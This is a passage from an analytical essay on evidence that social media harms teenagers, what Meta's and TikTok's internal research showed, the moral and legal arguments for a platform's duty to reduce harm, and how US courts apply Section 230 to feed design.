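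In December 2023 a committee of the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine was more cautious. Its report, *Social Media and Adolescent Health*, found that the research did not support the conclusion that social media changes adolescents' health across the whole population. The report predates the 2025 ABCD analyses, and it did not declare the platforms safe. It described possible harms and benefits that vary among teenagers, and called for industry design standards and better access to the companies' data. Nearly every study above had to rely on teenagers' or parents' memories of screen time, while the companies had exact records of what each user saw and for how long.

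## What the companies' own research found

The companies study their users too, and leaks and lawsuits have made some of this research public. In a study called MYST, for example, Meta linked the survey answers of about 1,000 American teenagers to what they had done on Instagram. But the public has seen only a selection of the research. Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, chose which documents to disclose in 2021, and lawyers suing the companies have since chosen which ones to show juries.

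Lawyers suing the platforms choose how to describe the companies' internal documents. Lanier (2026), in *Testimony of Rachel Lanier*, presented many exhibits to a US Senate subcommittee after helping to win the first jury verdict against Meta and Google over social media addiction. One is a Meta slide reporting that eighth graders who use social media for ten or more hours a week have a 56% higher risk of being unhappy. Lanier writes that Meta compiled this research, but the slide credits a 2017 book by Twenge. The slide is evidence that Meta's staff had read outside research, but not that their own data confirmed it. In MYST, teenagers with more signs of problematic use had parents who supervised them more. Lanier concludes that the platform's design overwhelms parents, but parents may also supervise more because their child's use is already a problem.

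With each document, it helps to ask three separate questions: what the research measured, what managers knew, and what they did.

### Instagram's surveys of teenagers

In September 2021 The Wall Street Journal quoted a slide from Haugen's documents: "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." The slide summarised a 2019 survey of users in six countries. Digital Wellbeing's *The Facebook Files on Instagram Harms* gives the number of respondents as 22,410.

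Facebook, as Meta was then called, later released the slides with its own notes. Facebook's *Instagram Teen Annotated Research Deck 1* explains how the survey worked. Each person said whether they had experienced each of six "hard life moments", picked at random from a list of 22, anywhere in the past 30 days. Those who reported at least one then answered detailed questions about one of them, including whether Instagram had made it better or worse. Fewer than 150 teenage girls reached this question for body image. Raychoudhury (2021) gave the company's reply and some of the results in *What Our Research Really Says About Teen Well-Being and Instagram*.

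| Teenage girls who reported | Instagram made it better | No impact | Instagram made it worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body image problems | 22% | 45.5% | 32.5% |
| Loneliness | 51% | 36% | 13% |
| Suicidal thoughts or self-harm | 38% | 49% | 13% |
| Anxiety | 40% | 48% | 12% |
| Sadness | 57% | 34% | 9% |

The "one in three" were a third of the girls who had already reported a problem with body image. If, hypothetically, 40% of all girls had such a problem, 13% of all girls would be saying that Instagram made it worse. The question drew fewer than 150 answers. A random sample of that size would have a margin of error of at least 7.5 percentage points, and this sample was not random. Michigan Public (2021) pointed out that the research was neither peer-reviewed nor designed to represent the country.

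Raychoudhury, then Facebook's head of research, stressed that on 11 of the 12 issues, more girls said Instagram helped than said it hurt. But those figures have the same weaknesses because they come from the same survey. People cannot easily tell how they would have felt without an app, so if the survey cannot show that Instagram harmed girls' body image, it cannot show that the app relieved their loneliness either.

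A second set of slides combined a survey of about 2,600 American and British teenagers with focus groups. According to one slide, 13% of British and 6% of American teenagers with suicidal thoughts traced them to Instagram. Facebook objected that the calculation left out everyone whose problems had not started on Instagram, which roughly doubled the percentages. Only 16 respondents, about 0.6% of the sample, reported suicidal thoughts that began on the app. According to another slide, teenagers blamed Instagram, unprompted, for rising anxiety and depression. This finding came from 40 teenagers whom the researchers had recruited because they were struggling, and the interviewers' guide included a question about how social media might make someone's mental health worse.

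The researchers presented both sets of slides inside the company in late 2019. Managers then had reason to know that some girls blamed Instagram for making them feel worse about their bodies, and that about a third of the teenagers surveyed wanted help controlling their time on the app. Meta says the research led to new wellbeing guides, a way to report content about eating disorders, and a setting that limits sensitive content. The ranking algorithm's target apparently didn't change. In a chat from October 2023 that Lanier quotes, an employee wrote that the core algorithm was still "literally just mathematically optimizing for vpvs and sessions" (roughly, views and visits) for teenagers as for everyone else.

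### Bad experiences and the official statistics

Arturo Béjar led Facebook's work on user safety from 2009 to 2015, as he told the Senate in *Written Testimony of Arturo Bejar* (2023). He later returned to work on wellbeing at Instagram, after his daughter had received unwanted sexual advances on the app. In Tansa's *Uploaded and Re-Uploaded*, Béjar recalls that when teams proposed goals for reducing the harm people experienced, the goals disappeared after senior executives reviewed them. He decided that only data would persuade the company, since it used data to make every decision.

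Instagram ran the BEEF survey, named after the Bad Experiences and Encounters Framework, from 27 June to 8 July 2021. According to slides by Instagram (2024), filed as a court exhibit, an existing survey concentrated on experiences that broke the company's rules, whereas BEEF also covered those that did not. About one in eight respondents aged 13 to 15 said they had received unwanted sexual advances on Instagram in the previous week.

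Meta's published figures made such problems look rare. They give prevalence, the share of all views that go to posts that break a rule. Suppose that 0.05% of views are of bullying posts, and that a teenager sees 200 posts a day, or 1,400 a week. If bullying posts turn up at random, the chance of seeing at least one in a week is

1 − (1 − 0.0005)¹⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 0.50.

A problem that accounts for one view in 2,000 could reach half of all teenagers every week. Prevalence also excludes unwelcome behaviour that breaks no rule, such as repeated messages from a stranger. One weakness of BEEF is that respondents decided for themselves what counted as an unwanted advance. It also did not measure whether these experiences damaged anyone's mental health, or whether ranking by engagement made them more common.

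Béjar testified in 2026 that he took evidence of harm to Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, Meta's then chief operating officer, Sheryl Sandberg, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. He said Zuckerberg did not respond. *His Job Was to Make Instagram Safe for Teens* (2023) reports that managers who had built their careers on lowering prevalence resisted the new approach. Meta denied rejecting it and said it acts on both kinds of measure.

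In August 2026 Béjar testified again in Oakland, California, at a trial that *Four States Take Meta to Trial in California* (Bansal, 2026) describes as the first of the federal cases to reach a jury. *Whistleblower Arturo Béjar leads testimony in landmark trial against Meta* (Ruwitch, 2026) reports that he said the company's culture put user numbers ahead of children's safety. Law360's *Zuckerberg Can't Be Trusted On Kids' Safety Online, Jury Told* reports that he also told the jury "you just cannot trust Mark Zuckerberg with kids". That remark is an opinion, and his account of what he sent to whom is better evidence of what managers knew.

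### Project Mercury

Project Mercury, a 2020 study by Meta and the survey firm Nielsen, came closer than these surveys to testing cause and effect by examining what happened when people deactivated Facebook. According to court filings by American school districts, participants who left for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness, and compared themselves with others less. Carrier Management (2025) reports that Meta then called off further work and did not publish the findings.

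According to the filings, Meta attributed the results to a negative "media narrative" about Facebook. Some employees disagreed. According to Firstpost, one wrote, "The Nielsen study does show causal impact on social comparison", and another asked whether Meta would look like the cigarette makers that hid evidence of harm.

Meta spokesman Andy Stone said that Mercury was a pilot meant to overcome expectation effects, in which people feel better because they expect to, but that it failed to do so. Legal Reader quotes him as saying it found only that "people who believed using Facebook was bad for them felt better" after quitting.

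The objection has some force, because people know when they have left Facebook, and a week is short. But the pattern Stone describes has two possible explanations. Suppose only people who think Facebook is bad for them improve when they leave. Their belief may have caused the improvement, or they may have been right that Facebook was harming them. Researchers could help separate these explanations by telling some participants, chosen at random, to expect a benefit and the others to expect none.

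A flawed pilot is normally a reason to run a better study. Meta did study the subject that year by taking part in the much larger election experiment by Allcott and colleagues, but outside academics had the right to publish those results. Mercury's results became public only five years later, through a lawsuit.

### Time limits that few people used

TikTok's internal findings became public in October 2024, when NPR and Kentucky Public Radio reported on improperly redacted passages of Kentucky's lawsuit against the company. According to the complaint, TikTok had determined that users form a habit after watching 260 videos. Kentucky added that some videos last only eight seconds, so a user could become addicted in under 35 minutes. At 30 seconds each, 260 videos would take more than two hours. Kentucky, not TikTok, inferred addiction from habit, and Anderson and Wood distinguish the two. People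 who watch 260 videos may also be the ones who liked the app from the start.

TikTok tested a time-limit tool that prompted teenagers after an hour of use but let them enter a passcode and carry on. Average use fell from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107, or 1.4%. When Allcott, Gentzkow and Song let adults set limits that most could not immediately override, use fell by 16%. Kentucky's complaint alleges that TikTok knew the tool had little effect, judged it partly by whether press coverage improved public trust, and did not revisit the design. TikTok replied that Kentucky had picked misleading quotations and taken outdated documents out of context.

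Instagram's reminder to take a break reached even fewer people. *Two teens in a thousand used it. Meta kept it opt-in* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a former Meta data scientist's testimony that the company rejected a proposal to turn the reminder on by default because of its effect on core metrics. A 2023 document quoted by MLex (2026) calls leaving users to opt in "ineffective" at reducing problematic use. According to another, Meta limited how often it promoted its tools "to minimize ecosystem impact". Only 33% of teenagers knew the break reminder existed.

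Managers also had evidence that defaults matter, because far more people kept like counts hidden when Meta hid them by default. *Youth Online Harms and Project Daisy* (2023) reports that Meta developed the feature to relieve teenagers' stress about likes, though internal documents suggest it also hoped to improve its reputation. Together, the evidence suggests that Meta knew its voluntary tools were doing little and that it weighed a stronger version against engagement. It does not establish that a default break reminder would have improved anyone's mental health.

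### What the lawyers took out of the slides

In Oakland, the states presented the jury with figures that outsiders could not have collected. The figures showed that teenagers on Instagram saw content about bullying, suicide and self-harm, hate, and nudity at 1.5 times the rate for adults, and content about eating disorders at 2.5 times the rate. These ratios do not measure how common such posts are, and teenagers may look for them more often than adults do.

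These figures came from an internal chat in July 2023, in which Instagram employees complained that company lawyers were removing the figures from slides for Mosseri. MLex reports that the lawyers also edited a line about teenagers and parents, changing "worried" about social media to "care deeply" about it. One employee guessed that the lawyers "don't want a paper trail" leading to executives who might have to testify. The same employee later passed on a lawyer's instruction to make sure the slides created no litigation risk for Mosseri.

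Mosseri told the jury that this was "all news to me" and that he had never encouraged people to bring him less information. Francesco Fogu, a design director who had been in the chat, testified that his team put the deleted material later in the presentation, and that the meeting led to Teen Accounts, a set of protections that Instagram launched in 2024. If Fogu is right, Mosseri saw the figures and acted. If the employees' fears were justified, Mosseri may not have known about the figures, but the company still did, because other people at Meta had kept them from him.

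The Oman Observer's *Meta study* describes another study by Meta, which found that teenagers who said Instagram often made them feel worse about their bodies saw significantly more posts close to eating-disorder content than their peers. The posts may have made them unhappy, or unhappy teenagers may have lingered on such posts, causing the feed to show them more.

Some of the most quotable exhibits are weaker evidence. Lanier cites a 2012 YouTube email that states the goal as "viewer addiction", and a 2016 presentation that describes the hoped-for app as "Addictive". People in the industry often use the word loosely to praise a product that customers like. YouTube's target of raising watch time from 175 million hours a day to a billion by 2016 is better evidence of its priorities, because readers don't have to guess what the writer meant.

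### Foreseeing harm and proving its cause

In October 2019 Meta temporarily banned filters that imitate cosmetic surgery, after experts and journalists raised concerns about minors. When executives debated lifting the ban in May 2020, a vice-president of product design wrote to Zuckerberg that one of her teenage daughters had twice been in hospital, partly for body dysmorphia, a distressing preoccupation with imagined or minor flaws in one's appearance. She did not expect "hard data to prove causal harm for many years, if ever", but urged caution because of the risk to minors. Zuckerberg supported allowing the filters without promoting them, and Meta lifted the ban.

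The email is strong evidence that Meta could foresee the harm, since a senior employee described it to the chief executive before the decision, but very weak evidence that the filters made anyone ill. The same is true of most of these documents. The surveys recorded what teenagers believed about Instagram, and the exposure figures are correlations. Only Mercury was designed to measure an effect on mental health, and it tested a week without Facebook, so its results cannot show which feature was responsible or why a particular teenager became ill.

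The companies are responsible for part of that gap. They already withhold new features from random groups of users for months, and could measure those users' mental health as well as their engagement. Documents unsealed in October 2026 describe Meta rejecting internal proposals to study its effect on teenagers' health while aiming to make academics "turn against" Haidt, according to Law360's *Meta Docs Reveal Plan To Discredit Teen-Harm Critic Haidt*. Law360's *Meta Should Keep Research Internal, Data Whiz Tells Jury* reports that a Meta analyst defended keeping user research private, telling a Tennessee jury that people would misinterpret it. The "one in three" headline gives the analyst some support, but Facebook released the questions and sample sizes that would have corrected the headline only after the slides leaked.

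## Does a company that causes harm have a duty to reduce it?

Evidence of harm does not by itself oblige anyone to act. The case that platforms must change their designs is a moral argument with four premises:

1. The design causes harm.
2. The company knows this, or should know it.
3. The company can reduce the harm at a reasonable cost.
4. Nobody else is better placed to reduce it.

If all four are true, the company has a duty to reduce the harm. The argument rests on the duty not to harm others, which most people consider stricter than the duty to help them. A walker who finds an open pit on a footpath may have some duty to fence it off. The person who dug the pit clearly has one, even if fencing it is a nuisance. A platform is like the walker if it merely fails to cheer up lonely teenagers, but like the digger if its design makes some of them ill.

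### Harm compared with what

An app can benefit people overall and still harm them through one feature. Suppose, on an invented scale, that an app adds 10 points to a teenager's wellbeing by keeping them in touch with friends, while notifications at night take away 3. The teenager gains 7 points overall, but would gain 10 from the same app without the notifications. A company deciding whether to redesign the app should look at the 3 points lost to the notifications.

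Some business ethicists use this reasoning to answer the objection that making platforms less absorbing would deprive users of their benefits. People can talk to friends, follow the news and organise protests without autoplay or late-night notifications. The reply works well for those features but less well for ranking, because chronological feeds tested in experiments were worse than ranked ones in some respects.

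The evidence for the first premise is uneven. Experiments and platform roll-outs suggest a modest average harm, but no public experiment has shown that one particular feature damages mental health. Philosophers have often assumed more than this evidence shows. Castro and Pham (2020), in *Is the Attention Economy Noxious?*, borrow the idea of a "noxious" market from the philosopher Debra Satz. They judge a market by whether it seriously harms individuals, whether it harms society, whether the people in it are poorly placed to choose rationally, and whether it exploits their vulnerabilities. A market can be condemned for failing badly on just one of these criteria, and they argue that the trade in attention fails on all four.

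Castro and Pham base their case for harm to individuals on Twenge's correlations, a few smaller studies and the rise in teenage depression after 2011. Later and larger trials found average effects below 0.1 standard deviations, so Castro and Pham's conclusion that the market's noxiousness is "no longer plausibly in doubt" is too strong on this point. They also acknowledge that social media may benefit older adults, since heavier users in that group report less loneliness.

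A company's responsibility depends on the total harm as well as the average, though companies can object that effects this small create no duty. A shift of 0.06 SD could in theory push thousands of people per million over a threshold for needing help. Small pleasures also add up across a billion people, and philosophers disagree about whether many trivial gains can ever outweigh a grave injury to one person. Where the harm falls mainly on a few users, such as people with eating disorders, the average is a poor guide to what the company owes them, just as a manufacturer whose product seriously injures one customer in a thousand is not excused because the other 999 were unharmed.

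Another objection is that the harm comes from other users' posts. Woods and Perrin (2019), in *Online harm reduction*, reply by comparing a platform to an office, a bar or a theme park. A bar's owner does not decide what customers say to one another, but does choose the layout, the rules and the number of staff. Similarly, a platform's owners choose its software, its terms of service and how much they spend on enforcing them.

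The comparison is convincing for a feed that sends one diet video after another to a teenager who lingered on the first, but less so for a cruel message between classmates, which could arrive through any messaging service. Streaks and late notifications can make people lose sleep whatever the posts contain. Legal liability is a separate matter, because US law gives platforms broad immunity for what their users post.

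### Consent and exploitation

A boxer who steps into the ring accepts the risk of being punched, so he is not wronged when it happens. If users likewise accept the risks of a platform, the company may harm them without wronging them. This argument holds only if users know the risks and are free to refuse them.

Woods and Perrin cite a survey in which 62% of people did not realise that social media companies make money from data. They add that platforms often update their software more than once a day, and that most of the changes are invisible to users. Users cannot consent to a change in the ranking formula if they have no way of noticing it.

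Users' freedom to refuse is also limited, because some struggle with self-control and some stay only because everyone else has. Castro and Pham quote a teenager who said that people who do not use social media "might miss out on plans". They conclude that many teenagers feel they have to use it, and perhaps they do. Part of their evidence is that 97% of American pupils in their last year of school used social media in 2015, but a product can also become that widely used because people like it. An adult who understands how a feed works and enjoys it has consented to at least some of the risk, but a 13-year-old's consent counts for much less. Casinos may not admit children, even those who want to gamble, for the same reason.

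Exploitation is a different charge from harm. According to the philosopher Allen Wood, to exploit someone is to use their weakness or vulnerability for one's own ends. This is not always wrong, since a basketball player may exploit an opponent's lapse in attention, but it becomes wrong when it involves disrespect. Some business ethicists argue that addictive feeds wrongfully exploit users by using their cravings to earn advertising revenue. Unlike a cigarette, a feed adapts to its user, and these ethicists see disrespect in getting users to supply, by watching, the data that make the feed harder for them to leave.

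If a company knowingly earns money from time that users would pay to avoid spending, it may wrong them even if nobody becomes ill and their mood never changes. But this argument depends heavily on the word "addictive", and Anderson and Wendy Wood found few adult Instagram users at risk of addiction. Learning from customers is also not disrespectful in itself. We object to a bookseller remembering a reader's tastes only if the bookseller uses that knowledge against the reader.

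### What the company should know

People are not usually to blame for harm that nobody could have foreseen. Ethicists who write about persuasive technology therefore hold designers responsible for reasonably predictable outcomes, whether or not they intended them. If someone persuades a stranger to eat a fruit and the stranger dies of an extremely rare allergy, the persuader is not to blame, but they could be if the allergy were common. Responsibility stays with people because a machine cannot be at fault, so a company cannot shift the blame to its ranking model by pointing out that nobody designed the model to find vulnerable teenagers.

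Their rules for designers also include a version of the golden rule, under which designers should not try to persuade people of anything they would not agree to be persuaded of themselves. A product team might apply it by asking whether they would want their own phones to light up at 1 am. The question is useful but an unreliable test of harm, since an engineer who sleeps through notifications may see nothing wrong with them. The ethicists also say designers should disclose their motives and methods, unless doing so would undermine a worthwhile aim. Few platforms explain why they sent a notification at a particular time.

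Without the words "or should know", a company could escape the duty by doing no research. Platforms already run randomised tests all the time, so ignorance is a weak excuse when they could easily test for a harm.

Woods and Perrin use the precautionary principle for cases where nobody can know the risk of harm in time. As a British government group on risk defined it in 2002, the principle applies when there is good reason to believe that harm may occur and the risk is too uncertain to assess with confidence. Regulators should then act before the science is settled, but they can let the activity continue with safeguards instead of banning it. Woods and Perrin argue that companies should welcome this approach because it protects them from politicians who might otherwise impose bans in a panic.

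The principle gives little guidance on how much precaution is enough. Precautions can also cause harm; turning off ranking, for example, might expose people to more abusive posts. Choosing between precautions requires comparing each one's drawbacks with the harm it prevents.

### The Hand formula

The best-known way of making that comparison comes from a case about a barge that sank. In January 1944 the *Anna C* lay at a pier in New York harbour with a cargo of flour. Workers moving another barge failed to secure the *Anna C*'s lines properly, and it drifted into a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in its hull. The bargee, whose job was to look after the barge, had gone ashore the evening before, so nobody noticed the leak. Two tugs with pumps could have kept the barge afloat, but it sank.

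In the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the barge's owner was partly to blame for leaving it unattended. Hand wrote that an owner's duty depends on the probability of an accident (P), the size of the resulting loss (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). An owner who omits a precaution is liable if

B < P × L

Wartime traffic crowded the harbour, which made an accident more likely, but the bargee could not be expected to stay aboard all the time. The court held that the owner should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours, and made the owner bear a third of the loss from the sinking. But it let the owner recover the whole cost of the propeller damage, because a bargee on board would not have prevented the collision. Anyone applying the formula to a design should likewise count only the harm that the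 precaution would prevent.

Suppose that a platform with a million teenage users is deciding whether to switch off notifications by default between 10 pm and 7 am. The following figures are invented:

- **Burden:** $3 million a year, made up of $1 million in lost advertising, $0.5 million for engineering and support, and $1.5 million for the inconvenience to teenagers who miss messages they wanted to see.
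- **Probability and loss:** each year the notifications cause a serious sleep problem in 0.5% of the teenagers, at a cost of $2,000 each in treatment, missed schooling and distress. The total is 1,000,000 × 0.005 × $2,000 = $10 million.
- **Harm prevented:** 60% of that total, or $6 million, because some teenagers will turn the notifications back on or stay up scrolling anyway.

Switching the notifications off would prevent $6 million of harm at a burden of $3 million, so the company should do it. The burden includes the teenagers' inconvenience as well as lost profits, because counting only the profits would leave out how the notifications benefit the teenagers.

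Suppose nobody is sure whether the notifications cause the sleep problems, since poor sleep may instead lead teenagers to use their phones more at night. If c is the probability that the notifications are the cause, the expected harm prevented is c × $6 million. The company could also run a trial to find out.

| Probability that notifications are the cause | Expected harm prevented | Best choice without a trial | Expected gain from a conclusive trial |
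|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | $4.8 million | Switch off | $0.6 million |
| 50% | $3 million | Either | $1.5 million |
| 20% | $1.2 million | Leave on | $0.6 million |
| 10% | $0.6 million | Leave on | $0.3 million |

A trial is valuable because it might change the decision. If the probability of harm is 20%, the company would leave the notifications on without a trial. A conclusive trial has a 20% chance of showing that they do harm, and switching them off would then bring a net gain of $6 million − $3 million = $3 million. The expected gain from the trial is therefore 0.2 × $3 million = $0.6 million. If the probability is 80%, the company would switch them off without a trial. The trial then has a 20% chance of showing that it can safely leave them on and avoid the $3 million burden, so the expected gain is again $0.6 million.

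If the trial costs $0.5 million, it is worth running whenever c lies between about 17% and 83%. Real trials are less conclusive than the one assumed here, but a company pays for a trial once and can use the answer for years. The company also need not leave every user unprotected during the trial, which would switch notifications off for a random half of them.

Many people object to a formula that puts a price on distress or lets a company's profits offset a child's injury. British health and safety law gives extra weight to protection. It requires employers to do what is "reasonably practicable", and Woods and Perrin explain that this allows them to omit a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. The law sets no fixed ratio, but if the cost had to be more than three times the benefit to justify an omission, the company would have to switch off the notifications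 whenever c was at least 17%, instead of 50%. Two people who agree that the probability is 30% could therefore disagree about whether the company must act, because they weigh profits against safety differently.

### Parents, rivals and other people with duties

Companies often reply that parents are responsible for how children use their phones. Parents can do some things a company cannot, such as keeping a phone out of the bedroom, and in some families that may be the easiest remedy. But they cannot see how a feed ranks its posts, and a parent who takes a child off a platform also cuts the child off from friends there. A company can change a default once for everybody, and Meta's tests of hidden like counts showed how much difference a default can make.

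One person's duty does not cancel another's. A driver who speeds past a school is still at fault even if a parent should have been holding their child's hand. *On the Duty to Be an Attention Ecologist* (Aylsworth and Castro, 2022) argues that digital technology gives people duties to themselves and to others, because distraction threatens their ability to set and pursue their own goals. These duties can exist alongside those of the company that designed the distraction.

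Competition is a better reason to doubt that the company is best placed to act. If only Instagram made its feed less absorbing, some of its users might move to TikTok. In the 2020 election experiment, people who left Instagram spent that time on other apps. A company that acted alone could lose revenue and prevent little harm, whereas a government can set the same rule for all competitors. A company that cites competition as its reason for not acting therefore has less reason to oppose such a rule.

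### Loyalty to users

Doctors and lawyers owe their clients more than reasonable care. They are fiduciaries, which means they must put their clients' interests ahead of their own, because clients depend on them and cannot easily check their work. Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, has extended this idea to online companies. *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (Balkin, 2015) defines an information fiduciary as someone whose relationship with another person brings special duties about that person's information. *The Fiduciary Model of Privacy* (Balkin, 2020) bases these duties on users' dependence and vulnerability, since companies collect users' data and use it to predict and control users' behavior.

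A duty of loyalty could go further than a duty not to harm. It might forbid a company from using a teenager's viewing history to keep them awake, even if nobody could show that the teenager became ill. But Balkin's theory is mainly about personal data, so it fits a personalised feed or a well-timed notification much better than endless scrolling or public like counts, which a company can build without knowing anything about its users.

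Khan and Pozen (2019), in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*, agree that the harms of large platforms call for legal intervention but doubt that fiduciary duties are the right kind. They argue that such duties would not address the deeper problems of market power and business models built on surveillance, and they fear that the idea encourages complacency and distracts governments from stronger regulation. They also object that directors cannot serve users without betraying shareholders.

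Corporate law gives that last objection some support. In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, a Delaware Court of Chancery case, a shareholder argued that most investors own shares in many companies, so directors should avoid profits that come at the expense of the wider economy. The judge, Laster, wrote that directors owe their duties to the investors in their own company, a point so basic that earlier Delaware judges had not felt the need to state it. Directors may still protect users when it is good for the company in the long run, but shareholders cannot use the argument about their other investments to make directors do so when it is not.

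Tuch sides with Balkin in *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries*, arguing that a legal duty to users need not conflict with directors' duties to shareholders, because shareholders have no right to have the company break the law. Investment advisers, for example, are often companies with shareholders, and they still owe loyalty to their clients. The commercial conflict is harder to remove as long as advertising rewards platforms for the time users spend on them.

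### A duty of care in statute

Woods and Perrin chose a duty of care instead of a duty of loyalty. They began publishing their proposal in early 2018 as blog posts for the Carnegie UK Trust, a British charity, and set it out in full in April 2019. The duty of care comes from negligence law, which they considered too narrow for the purpose. Courts seldom compensate people for mental suffering that falls short of a recognised psychiatric illness and rarely hold one party liable for what another does.

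Their model was the Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974, which requires employers to keep their workers safe so far as is reasonably practicable but mostly leaves the methods to them. Social media companies would have a similar duty to protect users from harm arising from the operation or use of their services. The approach resembles pollution control. The regulator and the company agree on a test for a harm and measure it, the company spends money to reduce it, and they measure it again. If the harm does not fall, the regulator can impose penalties.

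Under this scheme, a company would have to show that it took sufficient care, and it would bear the cost of reducing the harm. Nobody would have to prove that its platform made a particular person ill. In return, individuals could not sue for a breach of the duty, although designated organisations could complain to the regulator on behalf of many people. The proposal aims to reduce harm and leaves compensation to other laws.

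Woods and Perrin also hoped to protect free speech by regulating systems instead of individual posts. That is easier with autoplay or notifications than with some of the harms they listed, such as harm to democracy, which a regulator can hardly measure without judging what people say. According to the Carnegie UK Trust, the British government adopted the approach in a White Paper later in 2019 and made it the core of its Online Safety Bill.

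### Warning, studying, redesigning and compensating

A duty to reduce harm can require different measures, and each needs different evidence to justify it. Warning users needs relatively little evidence, because a warning places little burden on the company and leaves the choice to users. Castro and Pham favour warnings for this reason. They suggest an unskippable message that excessive screen time is dangerous to mental health, modelled on the 1965 American law that put health warnings on cigarettes. The share of Americans who recognised smoking as a cause of heart disease rose from 41% in 1954 to 91% in 2013.

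A warning still has to be accurate, and this one goes beyond the evidence, because total screen time is a poor predictor of mental health. A narrower message would be easier to defend, such as a notice to teenagers that night notifications may disturb their sleep, with instructions for turning them off. Warnings may also achieve little by themselves. TikTok's one-hour prompt barely changed teenagers' use, and in the history of smoking that Castro and Pham cite, much of the decline in smoking is credited to taxes, advertising bans and smoke-free places.

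The duty to study harm is strongest when the evidence is mixed, as the trial in the notification example shows. It is also the duty companies can least easily pass to others, because they hold the data and control the features. Publishing the results matters too, because hiding them leaves parents and regulators no better able to act.

Redesign requires better evidence, but not certainty. The expected reduction in harm only has to justify the cost, whichever users turn out to benefit. Critics usually object that redesign is paternalistic, meaning that it overrides people's choices for their own good. But a default that users can reverse barely limits their choices, and a company that stops sending messages at night is ending its own attempt to influence them. A compulsory time limit for adults would be paternalistic and would need a stronger justification. The objection is weaker for children,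 because adults already make many decisions for them, though a 17-year-old can reasonably expect more say than a 10-year-old.

Compensation normally requires evidence that the design harmed a particular person. Suppose that a platform raises the share of its users who are depressed from 5% to 6%. Among a million users, that is 10,000 extra cases, which would be a powerful reason to change the design. But 60,000 users are now depressed, and 50,000 of them would have been depressed anyway. If r is the risk with the platform divided by the risk without it, the chance that the platform caused a given user's depression is

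(r − 1) / r = (1.2 − 1) / 1.2 ≈ 17%

Civil courts usually ask whether the defendant's conduct more likely than not caused the injury. On these statistics alone, r would have to be above 2 to meet that standard. The calculation also assumes that the platform prevents no cases of depression, and it treats all depressed users alike, but records of what happened to one person can change the answer. A teenager whose feed filled with diet videos for weeks before they developed an eating disorder has a stronger claim than the average suggests, and the company may hold the only complete record of what the teenager saw.

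## When US law treats a feed as a product and when as speech

Anyone who sues a platform in the United States has to overcome two defences before a jury considers whether the platform's design made them ill. Section 230, a 1996 federal statute, bars claims that treat an online service as the publisher of what its users post. The First Amendment, which limits the government's power to restrict speech, may protect a company's own choices about what to show. The amendment applies to private lawsuits as well as statutes, because a court that makes a company pay damages for speech is using the government's power.

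### What Section 230 protects

Congress wrote Section 230 in response to a 1995 defamation case against Prodigy, which ran online bulletin boards. A New York court had to decide whether Prodigy was a publisher, which is liable for the defamatory statements it prints, or a distributor, which is liable only if it knows about them. Judge Keenan recounts in *M.P. v. Meta Platforms Inc* (2025) that the court treated Prodigy as a publisher because it screened and edited its users' messages. A service that tried to remove offensive posts therefore faced more liability than one that removed nothing. Congress reversed that result by barring anyone from treating an online service as "the publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provides.

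Nobody disputes that social media companies run online services, so the arguments are about what counts as publishing and whose information is at issue. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, in the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motions to Dismiss*, reviews how the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, has drawn the line:

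- *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021) concerned a Snapchat filter that displayed the user's speed. Young people died in a crash at over 100 miles an hour while one of them had the filter open. Their parents could sue, because Snap had made the filter and could have removed it without touching anyone's posts.
- In *Doe v. Internet Brands* (2016), a man-made trap caught an aspiring model, who was assaulted at a fake audition advertised on a website. She could sue for failure to warn, because the company had learned of the scheme from an outside source and could have warned users without changing any post.
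- In *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software* (2019), a mother could not sue a site that had recommended a message board to her son, who bought drugs through it and died of an overdose. The court saw the recommendation as a neutral tool for putting users in touch.

People who say social media harmed them have modelled their claims on earlier ones that succeeded. They argue that a feature is a defective product, or that the company designed it negligently, and that the company could have fixed it or warned about it without removing any posts.

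### Feature by feature in the federal cases

Judge Gonzalez Rogers oversees the federal lawsuits against Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap. In November 2023 she ruled on the main claims by individual users. Both sides wanted an all-or-nothing ruling, but she considered each feature separately, asking whether a company could fix the alleged defect without changing what it published.

| Alleged defect | Does Section 230 bar the claim? | Does the First Amendment bar it? |
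|---|---|---|
| Weak parental controls, no tools for limiting one's own time, weak age checks, obstacles to deleting an account | No | No |
| Appearance filters, and no labels on filtered images | No | No |
| Timing of notifications about the company's own content, such as Snapchat's awards | No | Yes |
| Timing of notifications about other users' posts, likes and comments | Yes | Not decided |
| No default limits on time, and no blocks at night or in school hours | Yes | Not decided |
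| Endless feeds and autoplay | Yes | Not decided |
| Algorithms that promote addictive use | Yes | Not decided |
| Recommending children's accounts to adult strangers | Yes | Not decided |
| Failure to warn about the defects | No | Companies raised the point too late |

The claims about filters survived because a teenager might be harmed by seeing their own altered face even if they never posted the picture. Section 230 did not cover Snapchat's awards because Snap creates them. That also makes them Snap's own speech, and Gonzalez Rogers saw no way to regulate their timing without changing when and how much Snap speaks.

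Under her treatment of time limits, a plaintiff can complain that an app gave teenagers no way to limit their time, but not that it failed to set a limit for them. An optional tool leaves the company free to publish as much as before, whereas a default limit would make it publish less. This distinction is in tension with Meta's own evidence that defaults reach far more people than optional tools do.

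On ranking, the plaintiffs argued that they were objecting to "automated attention farming" and not to any post. They said TikTok's algorithm relies more on how long people watch than on what a video is about. Gonzalez Rogers replied that the motive makes no difference, because choosing what to show, when and to whom is publishing, whether an editor or an algorithm does it. If trying to hold people's attention removed the protection, she said, any website that earned money by interesting its users would lose it.

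The plaintiffs could not sue over an endless feed itself, but they could sue over the failure to warn them about it, because a company can post a warning without altering the feed. When Gonzalez Rogers later considered the claims by states and school districts, she expressed "skepticism" about their "novel" warning theories but let them continue "for now", according to the Ninth Circuit's *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026). Before the states' trial in August 2026, she mostly refused to decide the case for either side without a jury, as Law360's *Meta Social Media Addiction MDL Headed For August Trial* reports.

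### A different line in Los Angeles

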